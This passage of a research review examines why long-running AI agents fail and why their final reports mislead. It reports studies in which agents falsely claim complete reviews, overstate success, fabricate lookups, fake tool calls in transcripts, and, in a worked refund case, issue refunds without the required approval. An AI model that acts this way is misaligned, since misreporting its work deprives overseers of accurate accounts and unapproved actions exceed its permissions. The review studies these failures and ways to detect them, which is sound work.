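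If eight layers each do their part correctly in 95% of runs, and their failures are independent, all eight succeed in 0.95^8, or 66%, of runs. If the failures are not independent, the figure could range from 60%, if no two layers fail in the same run, to 95%, if all eight always fail in the same runs.

The layers probably don't fail equally often either. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) classifies 397 failures described in research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. The research papers emphasised planning, reasoning and perception, while the GitHub failures were concentrated in execution, tools and outside services. Li and colleagues warn that this difference may reflect what people notice and report. Poor plans can be harder to notice than broken tools, which usually produce an error message.

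### Does accuracy stay constant?

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Each model got a dictionary pairing five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, half of the runs would have stayed flawless for 69 turns. But even for Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, the share of flawless runs fell below 50% within 15 turns, which corresponds to an average accuracy of at most 95.5% per turn.

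The decline could come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes that accumulate in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length accounts for part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy over a long, correct history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

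Self-conditioning can't reduce the number of flawless runs, because it starts only after the first mistake. It matters in work that is still useful after one mistake, such as a list of separate refunds, where an early error could make later entries less reliable.

Models that reason in writing before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that these models' training rewards getting the task right rather than continuing the text in front of them. The models also no longer see their earlier reasoning, so they work out each turn from scratch. Most current agents use models of this kind, so self-conditioning may be a smaller problem for them than for the models in the first test.

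Sinha and colleagues' task, adding numbers, is much simpler than most agents' work. They describe success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, where the agent has many possible actions and can sometimes correct a mistake. But they also found self-conditioning in three benchmarks that were more realistic.

### From steps to hours

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, therefore measures a task's length by the time people need to complete it, not by the number of steps. It then estimates an agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

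Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human work. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, calls this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, success declines like the radioactivity of a decaying substance, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

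```
success on a task of length t   = 0.5^(t / 50% horizon)
horizon at success rate s       = 50% horizon × ln s / ln 0.5
```

An agent that completes half of one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks, because it would have to get through both days. Its 80% horizon would be 0.32 times its 50% horizon, its 90% horizon 0.15 times, and its 99% horizon about 0.014 times. The formula is the step formula with minutes in place of steps, and it also assumes that any failed part ruins the whole task.

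Ord found that this curve fitted METR's results on 170 tasks about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. That ratio of 0.25 is close to the curve's 0.32, given how noisy the data are. But the ratio appears to be below 0.32 for other models too. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25.

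People don't fit the constant-hazard curve well. In METR's data, they succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard, their success rate would halve with every additional 1.5 hours and fall below 1% for 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better than AI agents at correcting their earlier mistakes, or that the pattern may arise because the data combine people of different ability.

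In February 2026, Ord gave up the proposal. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted the data with a Weibull curve. This curve has an extra number, k, that shows how the hazard changes:

```
success on a task of length t = exp(−(t / scale)^k)

k = 1   constant hazard
k < 1   hazard falls as the task goes on
k > 1   hazard rises as the task goes on
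```

Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model, at around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. If the hazard really falls, an agent does better on very long tasks than its half-life would lead us to expect, and worse on short ones.

### Why METR's horizons don't settle the matter

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, seems to be a test case because its time horizons are so long. In May 2026, METR estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more for a 50% success rate, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and at 3 hours 6 minutes for an 80% success rate.

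| Source of the 80% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 16 hours |
|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5 h 9 min |
| Weibull curve with k = 0.6 | 2 h 25 min |
| METR's estimate | 3 h 6 min |

METR's figure is closer to the curve with a falling hazard. But under a constant hazard, an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes implies a 50% horizon of about 9.6 hours, which is inside METR's interval. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its collection has too few long tasks.

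The curve mixes tasks of different difficulty, so better measurements of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, with a half-life of one hour for half of the tasks and eight hours for the rest. The average success rate falls by 29% over the first hour of task length, but by only 9% between eight and nine hours. By then, the agent fails almost all of the harder tasks, so the average mostly reflects the easier ones, and the hazard appears to fall even though it is constant within every task.

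Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026) proved it in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. METR's curve has a fixed mathematical form, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon depends only on the curve's slope. When that ratio is below one quarter, as it is for Mythos Preview (0.19), tasks with constant, falling or rising hazard can all produce the same curve. A Weibull fit with k below 1, like Hamilton's, can't distinguish between these cases either.

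Running the same task twice gives more information. Suppose an agent solves half of the tasks of a certain length. Both runs succeed on 50% of the tasks if it always solves the same half, but on only 25% if every task is a coin toss. Zhao compares such pairs of runs with single runs on longer tasks. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as a two-hour task once. If the pairs succeed more often than the single runs, doubling the length has more than doubled the total hazard, which suggests that the hazard rises.

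Zhao applied this method to METR's two public sets of results and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in the main analyses. For the five strongest models in the older set, the evidence suggested that the hazard rises over at least part of the range. In the newer set, the basic analysis suggested the same for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks with measured rather than estimated human times.

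These results assume that repeated runs are independent, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues. The data can't confirm these assumptions, and would look the same if tasks became harder for agents faster than they became longer for people. A direct test would give agents the same task at several lengths.

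The half-life is therefore a rough guide for tasks near an agent's 50% horizon, but a poor one for work that has to be dependable. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's fit about equally well, yet the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long. A shop that wants 99 of 100 refund runs to be right can't tell from these curves how long a run can be.

### Errors that cluster and errors that get repaired

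An average error rate also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. In 100 runs of 100 steps each, a 1% error rate means 100 mistakes. If the mistakes occur independently, about 37 runs are flawless. If they all occur in ten runs, with ten mistakes each, 90 runs are flawless.

Agents' errors cluster in at least some tasks. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, compared the state implied by an agent's actions with the true state recorded by the benchmark at each step. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, errors formed more clusters and larger bursts than they would have if they were independent and occurred at the same average rate. A calculation that let the agent switch between good and bad spells matched the observed pattern more closely.

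An agent can keep taking valid actions after its understanding of the task has become wrong, as Song and Cai found on questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The gap between the validity of the agents' actions and the accuracy of their understanding was greatest when they drew intermediate conclusions. Checking that each tool call is valid would therefore miss many of these errors.

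The formula p^n also assumes that no mistake is repaired. If the agent repairs a share r of its mistakes before they do harm, the harmful error rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p) × (1 − r). With p at 99%, an agent that repairs nine in ten mistakes can take 693 steps before half of its runs fail, the same number as an agent that is 99.9% accurate and repairs nothing.

Small models seem far from that rate. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) examined ordinary runs by Qwen3-8B on two tool-use benchmarks, with GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge. About 84% of the runs contained at least one error. The agent later repaired 18.7% of its wrong steps, which would extend the 69 steps in the formula to only 85. Among runs with errors, it repaired all of them in 14.2% of runs overall, but in only 3.4% on τ²-bench. These figures describe the model before the paper's training method for improving recovery was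 applied, and larger models may do much better.

Recovery also depends on what the agent observes. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, Song and Cai found that agents abandoned wrong beliefs quickly. They also often abandoned correct ones, so good judgement alone doesn't explain this. An agent that expects a cup in a room and finds none has immediate evidence against its belief, while a customer-service agent that has misread a policy may finish the conversation without seeing any evidence of its mistake.

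No single formula covers all of these effects. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on long tasks and lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict agents' reliability on such tasks.

### Why an omission is different from an error

All these calculations count wrong steps. An error puts something false into a run, such as a wrong total or order number, while an omission leaves out something true, such as the ten orders the shop's search tool cut off or the $200 rule the summary dropped.

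A false item can conflict with something else in the context, which gives the agent a chance to notice the error. If the agent refunds order 1024 instead of 1042, for example, the name in the reply may differ from the name on its list. A missing item creates no such conflict. The 50 rows the refund agent received were accurate and matched both its saved file and the payment provider's records for those orders.

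More processing doesn't help, for a reason that information theory calls the data-processing inequality. Suppose one program produces Y from a source X, and another produces Z from Y alone:

```
X → Y → Z

information in Z about X  ≤  information in Y about X
```

In the refund run, X is the shop's order database and Y is the list of 50 rows. Z is anything the agent derives from the list, including its summary, final check and report. A stronger model or a second reviewer given the same 50 rows only produces another Z, so neither can work out which ten orders are missing.

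A good reviewer might still be suspicious that the tool returned exactly 50 rows, because they know how search tools generally behave. That suspicion is useful only if it leads the agent to query the database again. A new query can retrieve information missing from the first 50 rows, so the agent is no longer limited to what they contain. Similarly, the agent could have recovered the $200 rule by going back to the saved trace.

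Omissions also add up differently from errors. In p^n, every step is a separate chance to fail, so longer runs contain more errors. A single omission can affect every later step that needed the missing item. The shop's search ran once, and ten customers got nothing. With 99.9% accuracy instead of 99% in the remaining steps, the agent would have made fewer errors with the 50 orders it found but still missed the other ten.

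Software can sometimes make an omission visible. The agent planned to finish when no rows were left. If the search tool had returned "rows 1–50 of 60", the agent could have seen that ten rows remained. Including the total would have added only a few characters.

Losses of this kind appear to matter more as tasks get longer. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on web, operating-system, database and robot tasks. They lengthened the tasks by adding steps that even a perfect agent would need or by joining several tasks together. As the tasks grew, faulty plans and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, became the dominant causes of failure. A language model assigned these causes, agreeing well with experts on a sample of 40 runs. The larger share of memory failures in longer tasks is hard to explain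 if every step carries the same chance of the same mistake.

### Where faults entered in 95 failed runs

To see how faults spread, someone has to read whole runs rather than count successes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. Instead of looking him up, it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The fault occurred well before the long wait that made it visible.

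Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for the origins of failure in 95 unsuccessful runs of systems in which several agents work together. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of runs on research questions, and 7 from MAD, a collection of mostly programming runs. For each run, an annotator recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure, how it spread, what contradicted it, and how the agents responded.

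In the Who&When runs, the fault entered a median of 18% of the way through, and the symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run later. In 37 of the 88 runs, the fault entered before the step that people had labelled as decisive, usually because that step relied on a false assumption already present in a plan or list of facts. The early median doesn't by itself rule out a constant error rate, because the first of many errors is likely to come early. Either way, someone who inspects only the last steps of a failed run will usually miss the cause.

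Across all 95 runs, 42% of the faults were poor decisions made with adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as a false claim to have looked something up, and 11% were observations that an agent misread or dropped. In ten runs, the managing agent gave its team a garbled task or a different one, so the original question never reached the agents meant to answer it. These runs most closely resemble the refund agent's omissions, because the team could work well and still have no way to discover the real question.

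In most other runs, the agents had what they needed to notice the problem:

| Finding | Runs (of 95) |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the fault appeared before the failure | 68 |
| An agent acted on that evidence | 7 |
| An agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on | 19 |
| The evidence was in an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent or tool flagged that something was wrong | 29 |
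| A response removed the faulty state completely | 0 |
| Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough | 35 |

In one run, a checking agent remarked that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually retried a step or made a new plan. This changed their next action but not the false belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form.

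Restoring an earlier state would often have failed for the same reason. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and a restored agent would have followed it again. Wang, Wen and colleagues estimate that an independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught the fault in 74% of the runs. That estimate is probably optimistic, because nobody reran the tasks with such a judge, and judges in Advani's tests often accepted runs that ended with a confident but false report.

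The annotator was a language model, Claude, and no person has checked a sample of its records. In 59% of the Who&When runs, the origin it recorded was within one step of the human label, although the two labels mark slightly different things. Both collections date from 2025, so their agents are older than current ones. The agents worked in sandboxes, and in 92 runs no action touched a system shared with anyone else. The study therefore provides no evidence about duplicate payments or other effects that are hard to undo.

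Every run in the sample had also failed. If a response had removed the faulty state, that run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The finding that no response worked completely therefore can't show how often agents recover in general. Li and Cai's figures are better evidence of that because they include successful runs, but they cover only one small model.

### The refund run, counted

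Of the 60 double-charged orders, the shop's agent handled 45, or 75%, as the manager had asked. One shortened search caused ten of the 15 bad results, and one lost rule led to four more. Without those two omissions, and with the manager's approval for the large refunds, 59 orders would have been right. The 75% therefore shouldn't be used as the agent's reliability per order in p^n, which would put the chance of getting all 60 orders right at about three in 100 million.

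The eight-layer calculation also wrongly assumes that a failure in any one layer ruins the result. Each bad result here needed two faults, one that caused an error and one that failed to stop it. Layers can back one another up, but the shop had built each one to rely on the layer before it.

| Result | Orders | What went wrong first | What let it through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handled as asked | 45 | – | – |
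| Never refunded | 10 | The search returned 50 of 60 orders | The plan had no second count |
| Refunded without approval | 4 | The summary left out the $200 rule | The harness enforced no limit |
| Refunded twice | 1 | The provider's reply got lost | The network library resent the request without a key |
| Total | 60 | | |

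## Why does the final message not show what happened?

The refund run ends with the message "All customers double-charged in March have been refunded." A run with no mistakes would have ended with the same message, so the manager can't tell from it that 15 orders were mishandled.

An agent's final message is a model output, like the tool calls before it, and the model writes it from whatever the context contains at the end of the run. Many different trajectories can end in the same message, so a reader who has only the message can't tell which one came before it.

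The first premise explains how a message can be wrong, but it doesn't imply that it will be. If the context still holds a full record of the work, the model can write an accurate report from it. The second premise is logically true, but its practical importance depends on how often bad runs end in the same message as good ones. If this were rare, a manager could rely on the message most of the time.

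### When an agent claims a complete review

Some of these numbers come from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026). In each of the five tasks in its test collection, OverclaimBench, an agent must review a set of files and write a one-page brief that includes how it scoped its review. Three tasks involve code, such as deciding whether a payments service is ready for release, and two involve documents, such as a software team's backlog. Each set contains 100 to 519 files. The tasks are feasible, with no deliberately broken tools or missing inputs.

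Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks. This left 1,140 runs. Eight models ran in their makers' harnesses, and the other four, which were open-weight, ran in Claude Code.

Agents often use searches and bulk commands that return parts of many files, so a list of opened files wouldn't show everything they had read. Smyth and colleagues identified the lines in each file that appeared in no other file. They counted a file as touched if at least one of these lines, not just the file's name, appeared in a tool result, whether the main agent or a subagent had made the call. This test is generous because one line is enough. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

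In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. A judge model compared the final message and the saved brief with the list of untouched files, and found that the agent misled the reader in 80.4% of these incomplete runs. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs, and didn't disclose the untouched files in another 27.5%. The share of incomplete runs that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

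Each task also contained between one and four planted defects, such as a backup job that failed while its status showed success.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
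| Left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

A claim of a complete review is therefore only weak evidence that the agent touched every file. Across all runs, 32% touched every file. Among the 775 runs that claimed a complete review, the share was at most 47%, even assuming that all 366 runs that touched every file made the claim.

When the agent falsely claimed to have reviewed everything, it missed defects at 1.8 times the rate it did when it touched every file. The unread material probably explains most of the difference. The agent reported 83.2% of defects when all the lines needed to identify them had appeared in tool results, and 1.8% otherwise. It missed even more defects in the runs where it admitted a gap, partly because many of those runs came from a task whose defects were hard to detect, but readers of those reviews knew they were incomplete.

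Reading a file doesn't guarantee an accurate report on it either. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a mathematical proof with a faulty step and asked for the usual approval. In some runs, the model approved the proof and restated the faulty step in corrected form, as if the file had contained the correct version. It also claimed to have checked the argument line by line.

These rates shouldn't be applied to all agent work. Smyth and colleagues made the file sets large and scattered the evidence across them, partly because simpler sets didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also used only five tasks, which they developed mainly by testing Claude Opus.

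### Reports on real work

Real conversations provide better evidence about everyday use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions between developers and coding agents in public software projects. Each report came from a different session, and its claims were compared with the conversation and tool records that preceded it. A claim was unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they supported. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

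Yang and colleagues classified such claims using a separate set of 339 claims. In each case, a developer had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted it was wrong or unsupported.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to a branch that the pull request (the proposed set of code changes) didn't use |
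| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent added four files to the six already in a folder and reported a total of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent blamed one component for silent audio without having isolated the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that its fix was in a pull request that had closed over an hour before the fix existed |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims fit several categories.

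Many of these agents had done real work, which makes their reports hard to doubt. In the first example, the tests did pass and the push did succeed. The mistake was to conclude from this that the requested delivery had happened.

The category shares cover only errors that somebody noticed, so they may underrepresent less visible ones. The 37.24% figure doesn't depend on complaints, but it comes from developers who chose to record and publish their sessions. Yang and colleagues present it as a description of their sample, not as an estimate for coding agents in general.

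After a developer challenged a claim, the exchange continued for an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent responses and tool use. The medians were three turns and 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raise the averages. Some of the time went into finishing or repairing the work rather than correcting the report. Developers expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in a sample from other sessions.

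A narrower definition gives a lower rate. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents, then looked for claims of completion that the coding agents' own records contradicted. It found such claims in 6 of 42 reports on newly built agents and 3 of 19 reports on attempts to improve an agent's score, or about 15% overall. The records didn't contradict any report that admitted partial failure, so an admission may deserve more trust than a claim of success, though the sample is small.

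The delivered agents could also mislead their users. In 13 of 33 cases where a builder had added features to an existing agent, the resulting agent reported outcomes that contradicted its own logs or stored state. One reported that its run was complete although it had left four of its five required output categories empty.

Users may never notice such errors. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and sort the failures that users described. In 679 of 6,623 failures (10.3%), the agent had misreported its own actions. One user later discovered that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it said it had.

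The 10.3% is a share of complaints, not of agent runs, and people may be more likely to post about something unusual or frustrating. Mittal and colleagues also described the failures to 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five of the 23 types. How many participants had experienced a type was practically unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit (rank correlation 0.03).

The participants generally expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, and they considered misreported actions both serious and hard to notice. Reddit posts can't include failures that nobody noticed.

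### Answers that no agent wrote

Sometimes no model writes the final message. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator agent directs other agents that browse the web, read files and write code. While annotating failed runs for *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues repeatedly found that the model provider's content filter had rejected a request from the orchestrator, which stopped the run. In these runs, the harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced.

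A text search found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the Who&When collection, and 25 of those 26 ended with such a fallback answer. The collection's annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of those 25 failures, usually the web-browsing agent.

The count comes from a simple text search, so it doesn't depend on the language model that annotated the rest of the study. But the collection contains only failed runs, so we can't tell from the count how often Magentic-One ends this way in general. Wang and colleagues recommend that evaluations report such runs separately from agents' own errors. Readers of the answer need the same distinction, because a fallback answer can look like a conclusion the agent reached.

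### Possible causes

Missing context can explain some misleading messages. The refund agent's last context didn't contain the $200 rule or ten of the orders, so the model couldn't have mentioned them without first retrieving them. But missing context is a poor explanation for the misleading messages in OverclaimBench. The largest set of files took up only 76% of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models, so the agents had room to read everything, and their tool calls showed what they had read.

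However, to notice that it hasn't read a file, a model has to compare the full list of files with the results it received. The unread file's contents aren't in the context, so they can't prompt this comparison. This might explain some of the false claims, but Smyth and colleagues didn't test it.

Delegation is another possible cause, because the main agent may rely on what its subagents report. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, where the company acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them." They also tested the effect of delegation by requiring six models to use subagents in 600 runs and forbidding them to in another 600.

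With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, but the share of those with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The number of misleading reports still fell, from about 276 to 183, because the agents covered more files. The experiment doesn't show how many of the false claims came from subagents.

Smyth and colleagues discuss training more than any other explanation. Developers train a model partly by having people or other models grade its work. If the grader can't tell finished work from a convincing report of it, training rewards both. A report that admits a gap may even get a lower grade than one that hides it.

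Two cases make this plausible. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, and OpenAI blamed graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a program that predicts the results of tool calls. In training, it learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised the scores a judge model gave it but didn't make the predictions more accurate.

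Neither study tested whether this kind of training causes agents to overstate their work. A direct test would train copies of one model with different graders and compare their reports. OpenAI reported reducing o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Three GPT-5.6 models, released later, still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. When models in the Claude and GPT families left a file untouched, the more capable ones in each family were about as likely to mislead as the weaker ones, so greater capability alone may not solve the problem.

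### Can the reader use the trace instead?

The information needed to check a final message often exists, because harnesses save traces and many models write out their reasoning. The studies above identified misleading reports by comparing them with traces and other records. But the person who receives the message may not be able to use that information.

The first obstacle is getting access to the record of what an agent did. Yang and colleagues point out that agents running on remote servers return a report or a pull request rather than a live trace. The record may also be in several pieces. To measure what agents had read in OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues had to add the subagents' records to the main transcript.

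Traces can also be too long to read. In their study of failed runs, Wang and colleagues left out seven traces of more than 200,000 characters, roughly 100 printed pages each, because they thought no person or model would read them in one pass. Shorter traces can still be hard to interpret. They list events in order, and as Mittal and colleagues note, users have to work out how those events relate to what they delegated.

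The record may not show what happened either. The tool calls and results that a harness saves are good evidence of what an agent requested and received, but weaker evidence of what effects the calls had, as the double payment on order 1042 showed. An agent might also tamper with its record. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

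Written reasoning is weaker evidence than a recorded tool call because the model produces both the reasoning and the final message. Smyth and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models' explanations left out what had influenced their answers. If the refund agent's reasoning mentioned the $200 rule just before a large refund, that would be good evidence that the model still had access to the rule. But a plausible stated reason for skipping the approval wouldn't prove that the agent skipped it for that reason.

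Software can do much of the comparison. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to divide a report into separate claims and compare each one with the records from before the report. It uses their categories to guide its checks and returns a judgement, the relevant evidence and a reason for each claim. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

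On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, FaithDetector found 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The simple request found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. FaithDetector correctly flagged one agent's claim to have built a list with "infinite scroll" when the saved code used a "Load more" button. It also raised a false alarm about a file that a successful installation command normally creates, because the agent hadn't confirmed that the file existed.

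The results may somewhat overstate the detector's performance, because the team that designed it also labelled the claims, and the detector and the labels could share mistakes. Such a detector might flag the word "all" in the refund message as unsupported, but it couldn't identify the ten missing customers.

### Reports that link claims to evidence

Delegation requires summaries, because a manager who had to read every tool call might save little time over issuing the refunds herself. She can work from a short message if she has a practical way to check the claims that matter.

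Yang and colleagues propose that when an agent says a task is complete, it should identify the file or version it means, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim, and anything that remains unverified. One agent in their study tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, then assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried. Their improved report keeps the successful test and its conditions, then adds, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked."

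A report can also be too cautious. If an agent withdraws every claim that contains a mistake, it makes no false claims, but the reader no longer learns what the agent did achieve. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether evaluators can tell an accurate report from one that is overstated or has too many reservations. They have not yet tested whether evidence-linked reports lead people to make better decisions.

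The evidence doesn't have to come from the model. Mittal and colleagues suggest that the system itself could provide screenshots or short replays of an agent's work. For the refund run, the shop's harness could fill in a short report from stored records:

```
Orders found:        50   (search result; total number unknown)
Orders refunded:     50   (payment provider)
Refunds issued:      51   (payment provider)
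Refunds over $200:    4   (payment provider)
Approvals recorded:   0   (trace)
Not checked:         whether the search found every double charge
```

The manager knows her rule, so she would notice a problem when she saw four large refunds and no approvals, even though the model had lost the rule. The difference between 50 orders and 51 refunds would point to the double payment, and the last line would give her a reason to request another search. The model wouldn't have to keep track of anything more, because the harness would take the numbers from the provider and the trace. But someone would have to choose the right numbers in advance. Without the lines on large refunds and approvals, the manager couldn't tell from this report that approvals were missing, as she couldn't from the original message.

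## Can the layers be separated and swapped?

The shop could have prevented its four unapproved refunds by using a model that kept the $200 rule in its summary, or a harness that enforced the rule. Before changing either, the shop would want to know whether the rest of the system would still work. That depends on how separable the layers are, and "separable" can mean three things.

Two layers are separable for description if someone reading a trace can tell which layer did what. A layer is replaceable if builders can swap it without changing the others. It is enforceable from outside if something other than the model ensures its rule is followed, whatever the model writes.

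| Part of the agent | Separable for description | Replaceable | Enforceable from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reading and planning in one model call | Yes, if the output shows both | Only together | No |
| Summary of earlier work | Yes | Yes, though later steps may change | Partly, if the harness stores rules separately |
| Permission gate in the harness | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An engineer may see from the output that an agent misread "double-charged" and then planned well for the wrong goal. But if a single model call both interpreted the goal and made the plan, the engineer can't swap in a better goal interpreter and keep the old planner.

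*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) describes a similar problem in a simulated bank. In one set-up, the model wrote its list of actions and then its message to the customer in a single reply. In several cases, the model corrected a date calculation halfway through the message, but it had already listed the cancellation of a loan whose 14-day limit had passed, and the harness carried out the list.

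### Older arguments about dividing a system

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if interactions are strong within its parts and weak between them. One of his examples is a building where temperature evens out quickly within each room but slowly between rooms, so each room can be studied alone over short periods. An agent's layers are probably less independent than that, because most of them read from and write to the same context. A long test result can trigger compaction that removes a rule needed twenty steps later.

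*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (David Parnas, 1972) compares two designs for a program that produces an alphabetical index. One had a module for each processing step, such as reading, sorting and printing, and a change in how the program stored its lines would have affected almost every module. In the other, each decision that was likely to change was hidden inside a single module. Parnas advised against starting from a flowchart when dividing a system into modules.

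The eight layers in this report follow the route of a request, as a flowchart would. This helps locate a fault, but the layers aren't necessarily the best boundaries for code. By Parnas's criterion, the $200 limit belongs in one module that the manager can change. The shop instead had the limit in the manager's message and the agent's plan, which dropped out of the agent's context at the same time.

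Rodney Brooks rejected functional stages in robots for a related reason. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986) points out that a robot built as a chain from perception to action can't run until every piece exists. Any later change to one piece must either keep its interfaces the same or require changes to the neighbouring pieces. Brooks instead divided his robots by behaviour. One layer avoided obstacles, another wandered and another explored, and each connected sensors to motors. If a higher layer failed, the lower ones kept working. Similarly, a refund ceiling in the harness still works when the plan is bad.

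*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), by Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark, describes a network that checked data on every hop between computers. One computer occasionally swapped two bytes while holding data between checks, which corrupted parts of an operating system's source code. Checks along the way can make failures rarer, but establishing that the right file arrived requires a check at the ends by a program that knows what the transfer was for. In the refund run, the ends are the manager's request and the customers' accounts.

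### The swap test

A swap test measures whether a part is replaceable. The experimenter changes one part, keeps everything else fixed and compares the results. A score for one model in one harness can be split into four terms:

```
score = overall average
      + effect of the model
      + effect of the harness
      + interaction
```

The interaction is what remains after the first three terms. If it is zero, changing the harness moves every model's score by the same amount.

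*SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 98 tasks from real research in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. A judge model scored the work against experts' criteria. Four models ran in both Claude Code and Codex, and the results for two of them form a clear two-by-two table.

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 47.0 | 32.9 | +14.1 |
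| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.1 | 37.6 | −15.5 |
| Average of the two | 34.5 | 35.2 | −0.7 |

Claude Code is much better for one model and much worse for the other, and the two differences are 29.6 points apart. These differences largely cancel out in the averages, so the harness appears to hardly matter. A team that chose its harness by testing with GLM would have the wrong one after switching to Gemini.

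These are the two largest of the four differences. Kimi K3 did 6.6 points better in Claude Code, and Seed2.1 Pro did 5.6 points better in Codex. *SciWorkBench* reports limited repetition, so some of each difference may be noise. However, GLM did better in Claude Code in all three groups of subjects, and Gemini did better in Codex in all three. Chance alone is unlikely to produce gaps this large so consistently.

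### Large gaps between harnesses

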